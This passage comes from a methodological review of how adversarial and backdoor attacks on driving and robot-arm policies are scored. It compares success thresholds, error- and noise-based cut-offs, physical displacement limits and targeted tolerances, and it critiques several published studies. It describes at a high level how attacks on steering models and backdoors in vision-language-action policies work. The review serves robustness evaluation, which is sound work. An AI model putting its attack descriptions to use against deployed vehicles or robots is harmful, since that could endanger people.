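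| VGG16 | 16.2% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 96.3% |

IT-FGSM had an average success rate of 36%, and the other four attacks averaged 98%. Deng and colleagues also made perturbations for one model and tried them on another, using Opt_uni and the two AdvGAN attacks. The average success rate in these tests was only about 4%, and the highest was 30.0%, for Opt_uni perturbations made on VGG16 and used against DAVE-2.

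### The two reasons for 0.3

Deng and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a threshold of 0.3. They plotted the success rate of each attack against the threshold and found that the rates for the universal perturbation and AdvGAN attacks stayed steady below 0.3. They write that the rates of all five attacks began to fall at 0.3. They also drew the paths that a car would follow with steering deviations of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a road image, and the path for 0.3 clearly went the wrong way. They add that users can adjust the threshold to their needs.

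The drawing supports 0.3 as a deviation large enough to matter in that scene, but it does not show that 0.2 would be harmless. It covers one road, and the effect of a deviation would depend on its duration, the car's speed and the width of the lane. The model may also correct its steering on the next frame if the input image shows the car drifting.

The description of the curves as steady up to a threshold of 0.3 cannot be right for IT-FGSM. Almost any perturbation succeeds at a threshold near zero, so its success rate must start close to 100%, but by 0.3 it had already fallen to 59.2% on Epoch and 16.2% on VGG16. The description could be true only of the other four attacks.

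Choosing the threshold after looking at the curves is also a problem. A threshold placed where the success rates begin to fall is the strictest one at which the attacks still look almost perfect, so the average of 98% for four of the attacks partly reflects how Deng and colleagues chose 0.3.

### The attacker's aim and the threshold

The fall near 0.3 may come from the attacks themselves. Opt aims at the clean prediction plus Δ, the same Δ that Deng and colleagues use to score it. The search minimizes

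‖δ‖₂ + J(f(x + δ), f(x) + Δ)

where J is a loss that shrinks as the attacked action approaches the target. The first term keeps the perturbation small. With Δ at 0.3, the formula as written rewards the attacker for reaching a deviation of 0.3 and penalizes any deviation beyond it.

The success curve S(t) is the share of attempts whose deviation is greater than t. If an attack brings nearly every deviation close to some value A, S(t) is near 100% when t is below A and near zero when t is above it. For example, if an attacker targets a deviation of 0.3 and 100 attempts produce deviations between 0.29 and 0.33, all of them succeed at a threshold of 0.25 and none at 0.35. If the attacker targets 0.5 against the same model and the deviations are between 0.49 and 0.53, all 100 succeed at 0.35. The curve falls near the deviation the attacker targeted, so it doesn't show where the model becomes hard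 to push further.

This is an inference from the formula, and it depends on how the search ends. If J is the squared error, the minimum lies slightly short of the target, because closing the last of the gap would increase the perturbation term by more than it reduced the loss. Most attempts would then narrowly miss the threshold, yet Opt succeeded in more than 91% of attempts on every model. Perhaps the search stops as soon as the deviation passes 0.3. This would fit Deng and colleagues' description of the 100-step limit as a way to stop searches that haven't found a solution in reasonable time. Either way, the deviations would cluster around 0.3.

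The argument is weaker for the other attacks. AdvGAN's training loss contains the same target, the clean prediction plus Δ, but its deviation on the road image from the earlier example was 0.41, while Opt's was 0.31. The two universal attacks produced even larger deviations, possibly because a perturbation that has to work on every image overshoots on the easy ones to reach the target on the difficult ones. IT-FGSM fell well short of 0.3 on that image, so its success rate probably reflects the attack's strength more than its objective.

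Deng and colleagues also do not say whether they made new perturbations for each point on their curves. If they made one set with an aim of 0.3 and scored it at every threshold, the formula predicts a fall near 0.3 for Opt. If they changed the aim with the threshold, the curves show how far each attack could push the models, so the fall is evidence about the models.

An experiment could settle this by varying the attacker's aim, A, separately from the success threshold. The evaluator would fix one perturbation budget for all attacks, because an attacker with no limit could reach a larger aim by changing the image more. They would then create separate sets of perturbations with A at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and plot a full success curve for each set. If the fall in success moves with A, it comes from the attacker's aim. If it stays near 0.3 even when A is 0.5 or 0.8, the models resist larger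 deviations at that budget. An untargeted attack that maximizes the deviation would provide a further check.

*SteerTrace* comes close to the last of these designs. Dai and colleagues set the target to the largest value of the attacked action in the dataset and limit every pixel change to 4/255. They set no success threshold, so the target cannot coincide with one. The average shift for FastWAM ranged from 58.0% to 90.9% of the half-range across four groups of tasks, while random noise within the same pixel limit moved the action by about 1% or less. Because the target was at the far end of the data, these shifts give a better idea of how far the attack can move the policy.

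Attacks on models that predict the paths of other road users show the same bunching. *DTP-Attack* (2026) reports that its prediction errors stay "precisely near the adversarial thresholds" and presents this as a sign of good control. When an attack is designed to find the smallest perturbation that still succeeds, its errors tend to land near the threshold the attacker chose in advance, and a success curve drawn from its results would drop there.

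### Effects on other results in the driving study

If the aim and the threshold do coincide, two more of Deng and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They conclude from the low success rates on unfamiliar models that attacks transfer poorly between driving models, unlike attacks on classifiers. But suppose a perturbation shifts one model's output by 0.31, just over the 0.3 threshold, and keeps 90% of its effect on another model. The deviation on the second model is then 0.28, which counts as a failure. A perturbation with no effect on the second model would lower the success rate by the same amount.

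The results fit this explanation loosely. Averaged over the six pairs of models, the transfer rate was 8.7% for Opt_uni, 3.7% for AdvGAN_uni and 0.7% for AdvGAN. Their deviations on the road image follow the same order, with Opt_uni exceeding the threshold by the most. But that is only one image, and Deng and colleagues suggest that Opt_uni transfers better because it distorts the picture more. They could test both explanations by reporting the deviations on the second model as well as the success rate.

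The other result is that adversarial training, in which developers retrain a model on attacked images to make it more robust, worked better against IT-FGSM than against Opt. It reduced IT-FGSM's success rate in all 15 combinations of model and training data, for example from 59.2% to 39.3% on Epoch, but Opt still succeeded in 90.3% to 100% of attempts. Retraining may have done nothing against Opt, or Opt may have reached the same target by changing the images more, since it has no fixed limit on the size of its perturbation. If Opt did need larger perturbations, the models became harder to attack even though its success rate stayed high.

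### Arguments for and against range fractions

The main argument for setting the threshold as a fraction of the range is convenience. The fraction has no units, so the same rule applies to metres, radians and throttle settings. It is short to state, and anyone who knows the range can reproduce the threshold. A more substantial advantage is that the evaluator can fix the threshold before the experiment, without any attack data, which prevents the kind of choice that Deng and colleagues made after seeing their curves. The evaluator needs to take the range from the machine's specification or the training data, because attacked outputs could widen it.

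The same percentage threshold can correspond to different angles, even though it has no units. Tian and colleagues note that the maximum steering angle varies from car to car. For a car that can turn its front wheels 25 degrees either way, 15% of the full range is 7.5 degrees, while for one that can turn them 35 degrees, it is 10.5 degrees. Machiraju and Balasubramanian's models instead predict the angle of the steering wheel, on a scale from −π to π. On that scale 15% is 54 degrees, but a steering wheel turns much further than the front wheels do.

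The more serious objection is that a policy may rarely use most of its range. In Chernikova and colleagues' data, about 70% of the steering angles lie between −0.15 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.3 is as wide as that whole band, so an attack could replace a gentle left turn with a gentle right turn and still count as a failure. An attack that locks the steering at 0 would succeed only on frames where the clean action is beyond 0.3 in either direction. If the model steers roughly as the human driver did, that is fewer than 30% of the frames. The car would leave the road at the first real bend, but the attack success rate would make the model look fairly robust.

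Deng and colleagues' threshold is also large compared with the steering angles in their own test set. A model that always predicted 0 would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.21 on that set, so the typical steering angle is about 0.21 in size. The threshold is nearly one and a half times that. It is lenient towards the model because an attack can change the steering by as much as ordinary driving requires without counting as a success.

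A narrower range, such as the middle 98% of the data, reduces this problem but does not address the other main objection, that equal fractions of the range can carry very different risks. For the same turning circle, a car's sideways acceleration grows with the square of its speed, so it is 100 times as large at 100 km/h as at 10 km/h. A robot arm can tolerate a deviation of 15% while it crosses empty space, but the same deviation may ruin the task when the gripper is about to close on a cup. No single fraction is right for both moments, and distinguishing them requires information about the situation.

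### Range-based measures in recent work

Papers from 2025 and 2026 offer few thresholds to compare with 15%. Most of those that divide by the range do not set a fraction above which an attack succeeds. Dai and colleagues, for example, divide their average shift by the range but set no such threshold. Lu and colleagues do need a cut-off, because their defence has to accept or reject each action. They divide by the range, then set the tolerance from the policy's behaviour on clean episodes, and they explicitly prefer this to a fixed value chosen by rule of thumb.

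Other recent papers do not use the range. *UniAda* (2026), an attack on driving models, reports its effect in physical units, with an average steering error of 29.2 degrees for one model in simulated videos. Converting this to a share of the range requires the vehicle's steering limits, because 29.2 degrees is 58% of a 50-degree range but 42% of a 70-degree one. *BadWAM* reports the average distance between clean and attacked actions and the task completion rate.

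Recent papers that state a cut-off on the action base it on something other than the range. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) counts an action as a match if it is within 1.5 standard deviations of the attacker's action. *ReasonBreak* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each of the attacker's goals, after subtracting the deviation already present without an attack. *STAGE* (2026), which tests how robot policies respond to changed instructions, derives its thresholds from harmless rewordings. These thresholds range from 0.645 to 2.798 in normalized units, depending on the policy and the tasks, so any single number would have been too strict for some of these policies or too lenient for others.

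## Setting the threshold from ordinary error or physical consequences

An evaluator can set the threshold based on how accurate the policy normally is or where the vehicle ends up after a wrong action, neither of which is reflected in a share of the action range. A statistical threshold uses measurements of the policy and its data to separate an attack's effect from ordinary variation. To set a physical threshold, the evaluator chooses an outcome to avoid, such as leaving the lane, and works out the deviation that would cause it.

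### The policy's own error

A policy's root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of its average squared distance from the correct action. An evaluator can measure it on unperturbed inputs and set

Δ = k · RMSE

With k = 3, an attack has to move the action by three times the policy's typical error. Deng and colleagues did not choose their steering threshold of 0.3 this way, but they report the error figures needed for the comparison.

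| Yardstick | Size | 0.3 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of VGG16 | 0.0906 | 3.3 |
| RMSE of Epoch | 0.0962 | 3.1 |
| RMSE of DAVE-2 | 0.1055 | 2.8 |
| RMSE of always predicting 0 | 0.207 | 1.45 |

If the models' errors followed a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, between 0.1% and 0.5% of their unattacked predictions would be more than 0.3 from the correct angle. Large errors are probably more common in real steering, for example at sharp bends, so an evaluator should count them directly.

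A deviation well below 0.3 is enough to make a model as inaccurate as one that always predicts 0. If the deviation d is unrelated to the model's existing error e, the RMSE under attack is √(e² + d²). For all three models, this reaches 0.207, the RMSE of always predicting 0, when d is between 0.18 and 0.19. An attack could therefore make a model no more accurate than one that never steers and still have a success rate of 0% at a threshold of 0.3.

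In *DeepTest*, Tian and colleagues tie their tolerance to the model's error. They altered road images with blur, rotation, rain, fog and other effects, and compared the model's steering on each altered image with the human driver's. They counted an error when

(human angle − angle on altered image)² > λ · MSE

where MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a multiplier. Taking square roots, the error has to exceed √λ times the RMSE, or about 2.2 times at the λ of 5 that they used for their main results. The threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a λ between 8 and 11 for the three models in the table, although Deng and colleagues measure from the clean action.

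Tian and colleagues describe λ as a balance between false alarms and missed errors. Its effect on the count depends on the type of alteration:

| Alteration | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes, such as blur and rotation | 23,391 | 330 | 3 |
| Rain | 6,133 | 741 | 63 |
| Fog | 9,018 | 4,448 | 2,801 |

Nearly all errors from simple changes were small, while many errors in fog were large. One model, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog errors at λ = 5. Tian and colleagues inspected the 6,339 errors they had counted at this setting and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms. They call this check subjective. It also covered only the images the rule had flagged, so it cannot show how many real errors the rule missed.

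Because the correct steering angle may be different after a large rotation, they also filtered the simple changes, keeping only those that left the model's average error nearly the same. This reduces false alarms, but it also discards any change that harms the model on most images.

A rule based on squared error is easy to misread. *DeepTest* lists an MSE of 0.10 for the Epoch model, but always predicting 0 gives an MSE of 0.043 on Deng and colleagues' test set. The 0.10 may be an RMSE, since Deng and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.096 for their own version of Epoch. With λ = 5, the tolerance is 0.71 (18 degrees on the 25-degree scale) if the figure is an MSE and 0.22 (5.6 degrees) if it is an RMSE. Stating the tolerance in degrees as well would remove the ambiguity.

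The main objection to an error-based threshold is that a less accurate model gets a higher threshold, so an attack must change its output more to count as a success. At k = 3, the thresholds for the three models in the first table are 0.27 for VGG16, 0.29 for Epoch and 0.32 for DAVE-2. An attack that changes the steering of all three by 0.3 succeeds against VGG16 and Epoch but fails against DAVE-2, the least accurate. A developer could therefore raise a model's robustness score by training it badly.

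The evaluator can answer this by reporting a second success rate at a common absolute threshold. The error-based rate measures how often the attack exceeds the model's ordinary mistakes, and the absolute rate allows a fair comparison between models. Alternatively, the evaluator can use the most accurate model's error as the threshold for all of them. In the example, that threshold is 0.27, and the attack succeeds against all three models.

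### The spread of actions in the data

A threshold based on the standard deviation of the recorded actions, like the tolerance in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model. But the standard deviation varies with where the data came from. Actions recorded on a winding road have a larger standard deviation than those recorded on a motorway, which makes the threshold looser.

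The variance of the actions a over all situations x has two parts:

Var(a) = E[Var(a | x)] + Var(E[a | x])

Competent drivers act differently in the same situation, and the average action also changes from one situation to the next, mostly because the road bends. Only the difference between drivers in the same situation indicates how large a change is normal. Suppose the overall standard deviation is 0.30, but drivers on the same bend differ by only about 0.05. A threshold of one overall standard deviation would then allow about six times the normal difference between drivers.

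To estimate the first term, researchers need several demonstrations of the same situation. A single drive along a road provides only one action at each point, but for a robot arm, researchers can put the objects back in the same places and ask several people to do the task.

### Random noise with the same budget

An evaluator can also set the threshold from the effect of random noise. They apply many random perturbations within the attacker's budget, record the deviations, and set Δ at, say, the 99th percentile. Random noise then succeeds 1% of the time, so a success rate well above 1% shows that the attack has a larger effect than noise. This gives continuous outputs the same contrast between attacks and noise that exists for labels.

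The noise has to be as strong as the attack. If the attack moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, the noise should do the same with random signs. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε has a root-mean-square size of ε/√3, which is 58% of the attack's.

The random control must also get as many attempts as the attack. If one random perturbation has a 5% chance of exceeding a threshold, the strongest of 100 has a 99.4% chance. An attack that keeps the strongest of 100 candidates should therefore be compared with the strongest of 100 random perturbations.

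For an attack that uses a physical object, the control can be an ordinary version of the object. *DeepBillboard* (2018) misleads steering models with patterns on a roadside billboard, and it also tests a drive past a plain white billboard. The predicted steering stayed almost straight on that drive, so the presence of a billboard alone did not explain the deviations seen with the patterns.

A noise-based threshold works best as a minimum. In *SteerTrace*, noise moved the robot's action by only about 1% of the half-range, so such a threshold would count a 2% shift as a successful attack, even though that shift might make no difference to the task. The threshold is also higher for a model that noise easily disturbs, so an attack has to shift that model's actions further to count as a success.

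### Several angle limits

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a generative model to turn sunny road images into snowy and rainy ones, then compared each driving model's steering on the original and altered images. They reasoned that a small change in steering could still be safe, and counted the changes that exceeded several limits (10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees) instead of choosing one.

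| Weather and model | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

In rain, Chauffeur and Rwightman look about equally robust at a limit of 10 degrees, but only Chauffeur has any changes above 40 degrees. Autumn's count in rain is the same at every limit, so all of its changes were larger than 40 degrees.

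Zhang and colleagues do not work out where the safe zone ends, and all four limits may lie beyond it. If the 25-degree limit applies here too, even 10 degrees is 20% of the full width. To find where the safe zone ends, an evaluator has to calculate how the car would move.

### From a steering angle to a sideways displacement

The kinematic bicycle model is a simple description of how a car turns. It treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel and assumes that the tyres don't slip. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, use it to convert a steering error into a distance. Let v be the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) and θ the deviation in the angle of the front wheels:

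1. The deviation turns the car at an extra rate of v·tan(θ)/L.
2. After t seconds, the car's heading is off by v·t·tan(θ)/L.
3. While this heading error is small, the car moves sideways at about v times the error.
4. Adding up the sideways movement over t seconds gives a displacement of y ≈ v²t²·tan(θ)/(2L).

Solving for the angle gives tan(θ) = 2Ly/(v²t²). For a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a displacement of half a metre, the limits are:

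| Speed | Held for 0.5 s | Held for 1 s | Held for 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.2° | 1.55° | 0.39° |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.55° | 0.39° | 0.10° |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.69° | 0.17° | 0.04° |

Doubling the speed divides the permitted angle by about four, and so does doubling the time. The same angle therefore carries very different risks at different speeds. On the 25-degree scale, the threshold of 0.3 is 7.5 degrees, which would move this car 2.4 metres sideways in one second at 10 m/s. A deviation of 0.1 counts as a failed attack at that threshold but would still move the car 0.8 metres sideways.

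The formula uses the angle of the front wheels. If the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, the limit of 1.55 degrees becomes about 23 degrees at the steering wheel. An evaluator needs to know which angle the policy predicts.

*DeepBillboard* uses a simpler formula, y = v·t·sin(θ), which treats the car as immediately travelling in the direction of the steering error. For a displacement of one metre, the threshold is 16.24 degrees at 40 mph over 0.2 seconds, and 19.8 degrees at 20 mph over 0.33 seconds. In the bicycle model, a 19.8-degree error at 20 mph over 0.33 seconds moves a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase only 0.58 metres, because the car needs time to turn. For small angles, the two formulas agree when the car travels twice its wheelbase, here 5.4 metres. Beyond that distance, the simpler formula underestimates the displacement, by a factor of 3.7 at 20 m/s over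 one second.

In the billboard tests, 268 of 900 video frames exceeded the threshold of 19.8 degrees. The threshold calculation assumes that the deviation lasts for ten frames, but the count treats each frame separately. If every third frame exceeded the threshold, the score would be 33% even though no deviation lasted long enough to move the car one metre.

### How long a deviation lasts

The time t is hard to choose. Epoch's typical error of 0.096 is 2.4 degrees on the 25-degree scale. An error of that size, held for one second at 10 m/s, would move the car almost 0.8 metres, so with a limit of half a metre the model's ordinary error would count as a successful attack. The model can still follow the road if its errors change direction from frame to frame or if it corrects them. A physical threshold should therefore apply to a deviation that persists. The evaluator can average the signed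 deviation over the time t, so that brief errors in opposite directions cancel, and compare the average with Δ.

Ghalan and colleagues take this approach with small steering networks in a driving simulator, where the disturbance is fog, night or low sun instead of an attacker. Their lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side when the car is centred. The car travels at 20 mph and has a wheelbase of 3.005 metres. They set t to 1.85 seconds, a value fitted to the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane on a simulated highway. These values give a tolerance of 0.84 degrees, or 0.6% of the full range from −70 to 70 degrees.

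Their verdicts for the highway do not depend on the exact value of the fitted time t. The verdicts stay the same if t varies within a window whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end, although the tolerance then varies by a factor of almost three. The window includes 1.5 seconds, which they cite as a typical human reaction time to a surprise.

Ghalan and colleagues first tested the worst frame against the tolerance. This rejected networks that stayed in their lane, and it ranked two test cases in the wrong order, which no change of threshold could correct. They then averaged the signed deviation over the lap.

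A whole lap is probably too long to average over. On the second road, an urban arterial, the average covered 133 points spaced 1.6 seconds apart, or about three and a half minutes of driving. A deviation of ten times the tolerance that lasted 1.85 seconds would take the car well out of its lane but raise the average by at most 15% of the tolerance.

Two of their results may reflect this. A network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every lap of the arterial in fog and in low sun, although its average deviation was only 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the average exceeds the tolerance at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, but this does not explain why the car left the lane, because it drove in both at full strength. Deviations to the left and right may have cancelled over the lap. The car also saw different images once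 it had drifted. A moving average over 1.85 seconds would match the derivation better and avoid most of the cancelling.

### Lane width and reaction time

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, define success by the car's path instead of its steering. They used road patches that look dirty to attack a 2019 version of OpenPilot, an open-source system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. An attack succeeds if it moves the car sideways by more than 0.735 metres on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds.

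The distances are how far a centred car must move sideways to leave its lane, based on typical lane and vehicle widths in the United States. The time is an average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. A lane-centring system relies on an attentive driver to take over, so a slower deviation would give the driver a chance to steer back.

This criterion also accounts for the steering mechanism, which can turn by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. If an attack makes the system command a 90-degree steering angle on one camera frame, the steering turns by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph, that moves the car no more than 0.3 millimetres. A threshold on the commanded angle would count this frame as a large success.

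If an attack turns the steering steadily at its maximum rate r, the deviation after t seconds is rt, and the displacement is about v²rt³/(6L). Suppose the limit applies to the steering wheel and the front wheels turn one-fourteenth as far. A car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase travelling at 45 mph then reaches a displacement of 0.285 metres in about 0.7 seconds and 0.735 metres in about one second.

Sato and colleagues simulated 80 scenarios, with attacks to the left and right in 40 driving clips. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how inconspicuous the patch was, and the successful ones took about 0.9 seconds on average. Speeds varied between the clips, but these attacks probably turned the steering almost as fast as it could go. They finished well within the 2.5-second limit, so a somewhat stricter limit would probably have made little difference.

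The fixed distance works less well when the car starts away from the centre of the lane. Sato and colleagues used the same required distances for all 27 starting positions they tested, and found success rates of 88% to 100%. On the highway, a car that starts 95% of the way to the right-hand limit needs to move only 4 centimetres to leave the lane on that side, but 1.43 metres to leave it on the other. Measuring the distance from the car to the lane line would give the correct limit in both cases.

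### Limits for robot arms

For a robot arm, an evaluator could derive a physical threshold from clearances. Suppose a gripper that opens to 80 millimetres has to close around a cup 70 millimetres wide, which leaves 5 millimetres on each side if the gripper is centred. If the arm has ten steps left before the grasp and the attack pushes it in the same direction at every step, the limit is 0.5 millimetres per step. For the arm in the earlier example, 15% of the full range is 15 millimetres per step, or 30 times as much.

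Rotations need a similar conversion. Tilting a bottle 200 millimetres tall by 0.075 radians, which is 15% of the full range for that arm, moves its top by 15 millimetres. That could knock the bottle against a shelf.

The clearance shrinks as the gripper approaches an object. In a simulator, the evaluator can calculate the clearance at every step and divide it by the number of steps for which a deviation could persist. As with steering, this calculation assumes that the policy doesn't correct its errors, so a policy that receives a new observation after each step may tolerate larger deviations.

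### When no physical limit is known

Some tasks have no obvious clearance. A robot that folds a towel can misplace a corner by several centimetres and still finish, or fail because it pulled slightly too hard. The evaluator can then look for a limit by adding a constant offset to the clean actions and increasing it until the robot begins to fail. They should repeat this for each action dimension, in both directions and at several stages of the task.

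Setting the threshold from physical consequences requires a simulator or a robot that can fail safely. Without either, the evaluator has to rely on statistical measures. The policy's deviation under random noise gives a minimum threshold, and the differences between demonstrators, or the policy's own error, can set a higher one. The evaluator should then describe a successful attack as one that causes an unusual action, without claiming that the action is dangerous.

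## Attacks that aim at a particular action

An attacker may want one particular action, such as a hard left turn, and not just a large change. Write a* for the action the attacker has chosen and a′ for the attacked action. A targeted attack succeeds when

‖a′ − a*‖ ≤ τ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where τ is the tolerance. The rule measures the distance from the attacker's action, so the clean action does not appear in it. Unlike a label, a continuous output almost never equals the attacker's choice exactly, so the evaluator has to decide how close is close enough.

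### Opposite effects of a small limit

Lowering the threshold Δ makes an untargeted attack easier, but lowering the tolerance τ makes a targeted attack harder. Suppose the clean steering is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, the attacker's target is 0.5, and the perturbation moves the steering to 0.35. The attacked action is 0.35 from the clean action and 0.15 from the target.

| Limit | Untargeted: more than the limit from 0 | Targeted: within the limit of 0.5 |
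|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | success | failure |
| 0.2 | success | success |
| 0.4 | failure | success |

A threshold that looks strict can therefore be very loose when used as a tolerance around a target. Deng and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 is 15% of the full width, but around a target of 0.5 it would accept any value from 0.2 to 0.8, which is 30% of the full width.

If the clean action is a distance D from the target, an attack that brings the action within τ of the target has moved it by at least D − τ. With D = 0.5, success requires a deviation of at least 0.4 when τ = 0.1, but only 0.2 when τ = 0.3. If D is no larger than τ, the attack counts as a success even if it doesn't move the action.

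A policy can be vulnerable even when a targeted attack on it fails. If the attacker aims at 0.5 and the steering swings to −0.8, the attack misses its target, but the car still swerves. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) makes this point about regression models in general, and so proposes a robustness score that combines two subscores.

Success rates for the two kinds of attack are also hard to compare. *AttackVLA* lists both in one table, where several attacks that only had to make OpenVLA, an open-source robot policy, fail its tasks averaged 100%, and an attack that had to make it carry out a chosen sequence of actions averaged 75%. The lower rate is not evidence of a weaker attack, because its criterion is much harder to meet.

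### Target points and target sets

An attacker may accept any action from a set instead of aiming at one point. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who replaces some of an agent's actions during training, so that the agent learns the attacker's policy. They reasoned that an agent can hardly learn one exact policy when a continuous action space contains infinitely many. For each state s, they therefore defined a target action space:

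A†(s) = {a : l(a, π†(s)) ≤ r}

Here π†(s) is the action the attacker most wants in state s, l is a distance and r is a radius. The paper calls the actions in A†(s) "acceptable malicious actions". A policy belongs to the target policy set if its action falls inside A†(s) in every state and at every step.

The radius serves the same purpose as τ, but the share of possible actions it covers depends on the number of dimensions. Luo and colleagues used a radius of 0.0625 for a slider with one action dimension ranging from −1 to 1, so the set covers 6.25% of the range unless it extends past an end. For a vehicle with two such dimensions, they used 0.31, which covers about 7.5% of the possible actions if the distance is Euclidean. With five dimensions, the same radius would cover only about 0.05%, making it a far stricter tolerance.

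After training, at least 98.6% of the agent's actions fell inside the set for the slider. For the vehicle, the share was also at least 98.6% with one learning algorithm but only 71% to 84% with another. These are open-loop measurements on states that the target policy had generated. An agent that strays from the target policy's path will reach other states, where its actions may fall inside the set less often.

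Luo and colleagues note that a larger set is easier for the agent to hit. It can also reduce how often their attacker intervenes, because the attacker does so only when the agent's action falls outside the set. In their setting, the radius helps define both the attack and how its success is scored, so two attacks with different radii are not directly comparable.

Luo and colleagues' set is still a region around one preferred action, but a target set can have other shapes. In the brain-signal study, the output only had to fall on one side of a limit. The wind-power paper calls an attack "semi-targeted" when the prediction has to stay between a lower and an upper bound. If an attacker only wants a robot arm's gripper to open and has no preference about the other six values, the set "gripper open, anything else allowed" fits that aim better than a target point. A target point would need a value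 for all seven, and an attack that opened the gripper while the arm moved normally could miss it.

The set can also consist of outcomes. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* defines the target as a set of final physical states, such as the bowl standing on the plate when the instruction was to put it on the stove. An attack succeeds only if the robot reaches one of these states and fails the original task. The paper also checks beforehand that the robot can reach the target when openly instructed to, because a missed target could otherwise mean that the robot was incapable of reaching it.

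### Actions that already match the target

The clean match rate is the share of clean actions that already lie within τ of the target. If it is high, much of a targeted success rate may not be due to the attack.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, by Syeda and Elmahallawy, compares backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a policy's training so that a signal in the input later triggers an action the attacker chose. The paper divides the difference between the policy's action and the target in each dimension by that dimension's standard deviation, combines the results into one distance, and counts the action as a match if the distance is below 1.5. If the distance is an ordinary Euclidean norm, a matching action can be off by up to 1.5 standard deviations in a single dimension, or by about 0.6 in all of the arm's six action dimensions at once.

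A tolerance of 1.5 standard deviations can be loose or fairly strict, depending on the number of action dimensions. Suppose the policy's ordinary actions follow a Gaussian distribution and the target is the average action. Then 87% of ordinary actions would match the target in one dimension, but only about 10% would in six independent dimensions. An evaluation therefore has to measure the clean match rate for each target.

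Syeda and Elmahallawy report "clean accuracy", the share of clean frames that do not match the target. TabVLA, an earlier attack that they reproduced, had a success rate of 73% on a pick-and-place dataset and a clean accuracy of 56%, so 44% of the clean frames already matched the target. Another attack in the same comparison had almost the same success rate, 74%, but a clean accuracy of 99%, so only 1% of that model's clean frames already matched.

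The two attacks also differ in the average normalized distance between clean and attacked actions, which was 13.56 for the attack with the 74% score and 0.77 for TabVLA. If these distances use the same units as the tolerance, TabVLA moved the action by only about half the tolerance on average. Syeda and Elmahallawy conclude that TabVLA did not work in their tests, despite its 73% score.

The overlap may occur because TabVLA, according to *AttackVLA*, aims to make the robot open its gripper, which is already open for much of a pick-and-place task. Syeda and Elmahallawy do not break the matches down by stage of the task, so this is only a plausible explanation. The term "clean accuracy" can also mislead, because it does not measure how well the policy works. The TabVLA model completed 86% of its clean episodes.

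The two percentages come from samples of 100 frames. If both samples used the same frames, and all 44 that matched without the attack still matched under it, the attack brought 29 new frames to the target, or 52% of the 56 that did not match before. If some of the 44 stopped matching, the attack brought more than 29 new frames to the target. An evaluator can remove this uncertainty by scoring the attack only on frames where the clean action misses the target. The evaluator can also choose targets more than 2τ from the clean action, so that every hit requires a deviation greater than τ.

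Syeda and Elmahallawy varied the tolerance for one of their own attacks on a cube-sorting dataset. The success rate was 44% at 1 standard deviation, 67% at 1.5 and 83% at 2, while no clean frame matched at any setting. Because the success rate almost doubled across this range, their conclusion that their results do not depend on the choice of 1.5 holds only for the clean match rate.

### One attacked model under four criteria

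A policy that predicts an action chunk gives the evaluator another choice, because some actions in the chunk may match the target while others miss. The policy in Syeda and Elmahallawy's main tests predicts 50 actions at a time. They scored one attacked model on the cube-sorting data in four ways:

| Criterion | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Share of predictions whose first action is within 1.5 standard deviations of the target | 71% |
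| Step coverage | Share of the 50 actions that match individually, averaged over predictions | 66.7% |
| Chunk match | Share of predictions whose whole chunk is close enough to the target chunk | 100% |
| Dynamic time warping | Success rate based on the distance between the two sequences after stretching or compressing them in time to line them up | 100% |

The same model therefore misses the target about a third of the time or never, depending on the criterion. If the scores come from the same predictions, the chunk match cannot require every action to be within 1.5 standard deviations, because its score could not then exceed the 71% for the first action. It probably combines the distances over the chunk, so close matches can make up for misses. For example, if 33 actions are 1 standard deviation from the target and 17 are 2 away, the average distance is 1.34, and the chunk would pass a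 limit of 1.5 even though a third of its actions miss.

Syeda and Elmahallawy give a cut-off of 1.5 for single actions but none for either whole-chunk criterion, so a reader cannot tell how strict the criteria behind the 100% scores are. They also report clean accuracy for single actions but not for whole chunks, which would show whether clean chunks pass as well. Both whole-chunk criteria also gave 100% for a second attacked model, whose first-action score was 81%, so they did not distinguish the two models.

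Small differences between the scores may be due to chance. In the paper's main comparison, the first model's first-action score is 67% instead of 71%. With 100 frames, the standard error is almost 5 percentage points, which is larger than both this gap and the one between 71% and 66.7%.

Syeda and Elmahallawy call the first-action score a proxy, and how good a proxy it is depends on how many actions in the chunk the robot executes before predicting again. If it executes one, only the first action matters. If it executes the first ten, step coverage over those ten is more informative than coverage over all 50.

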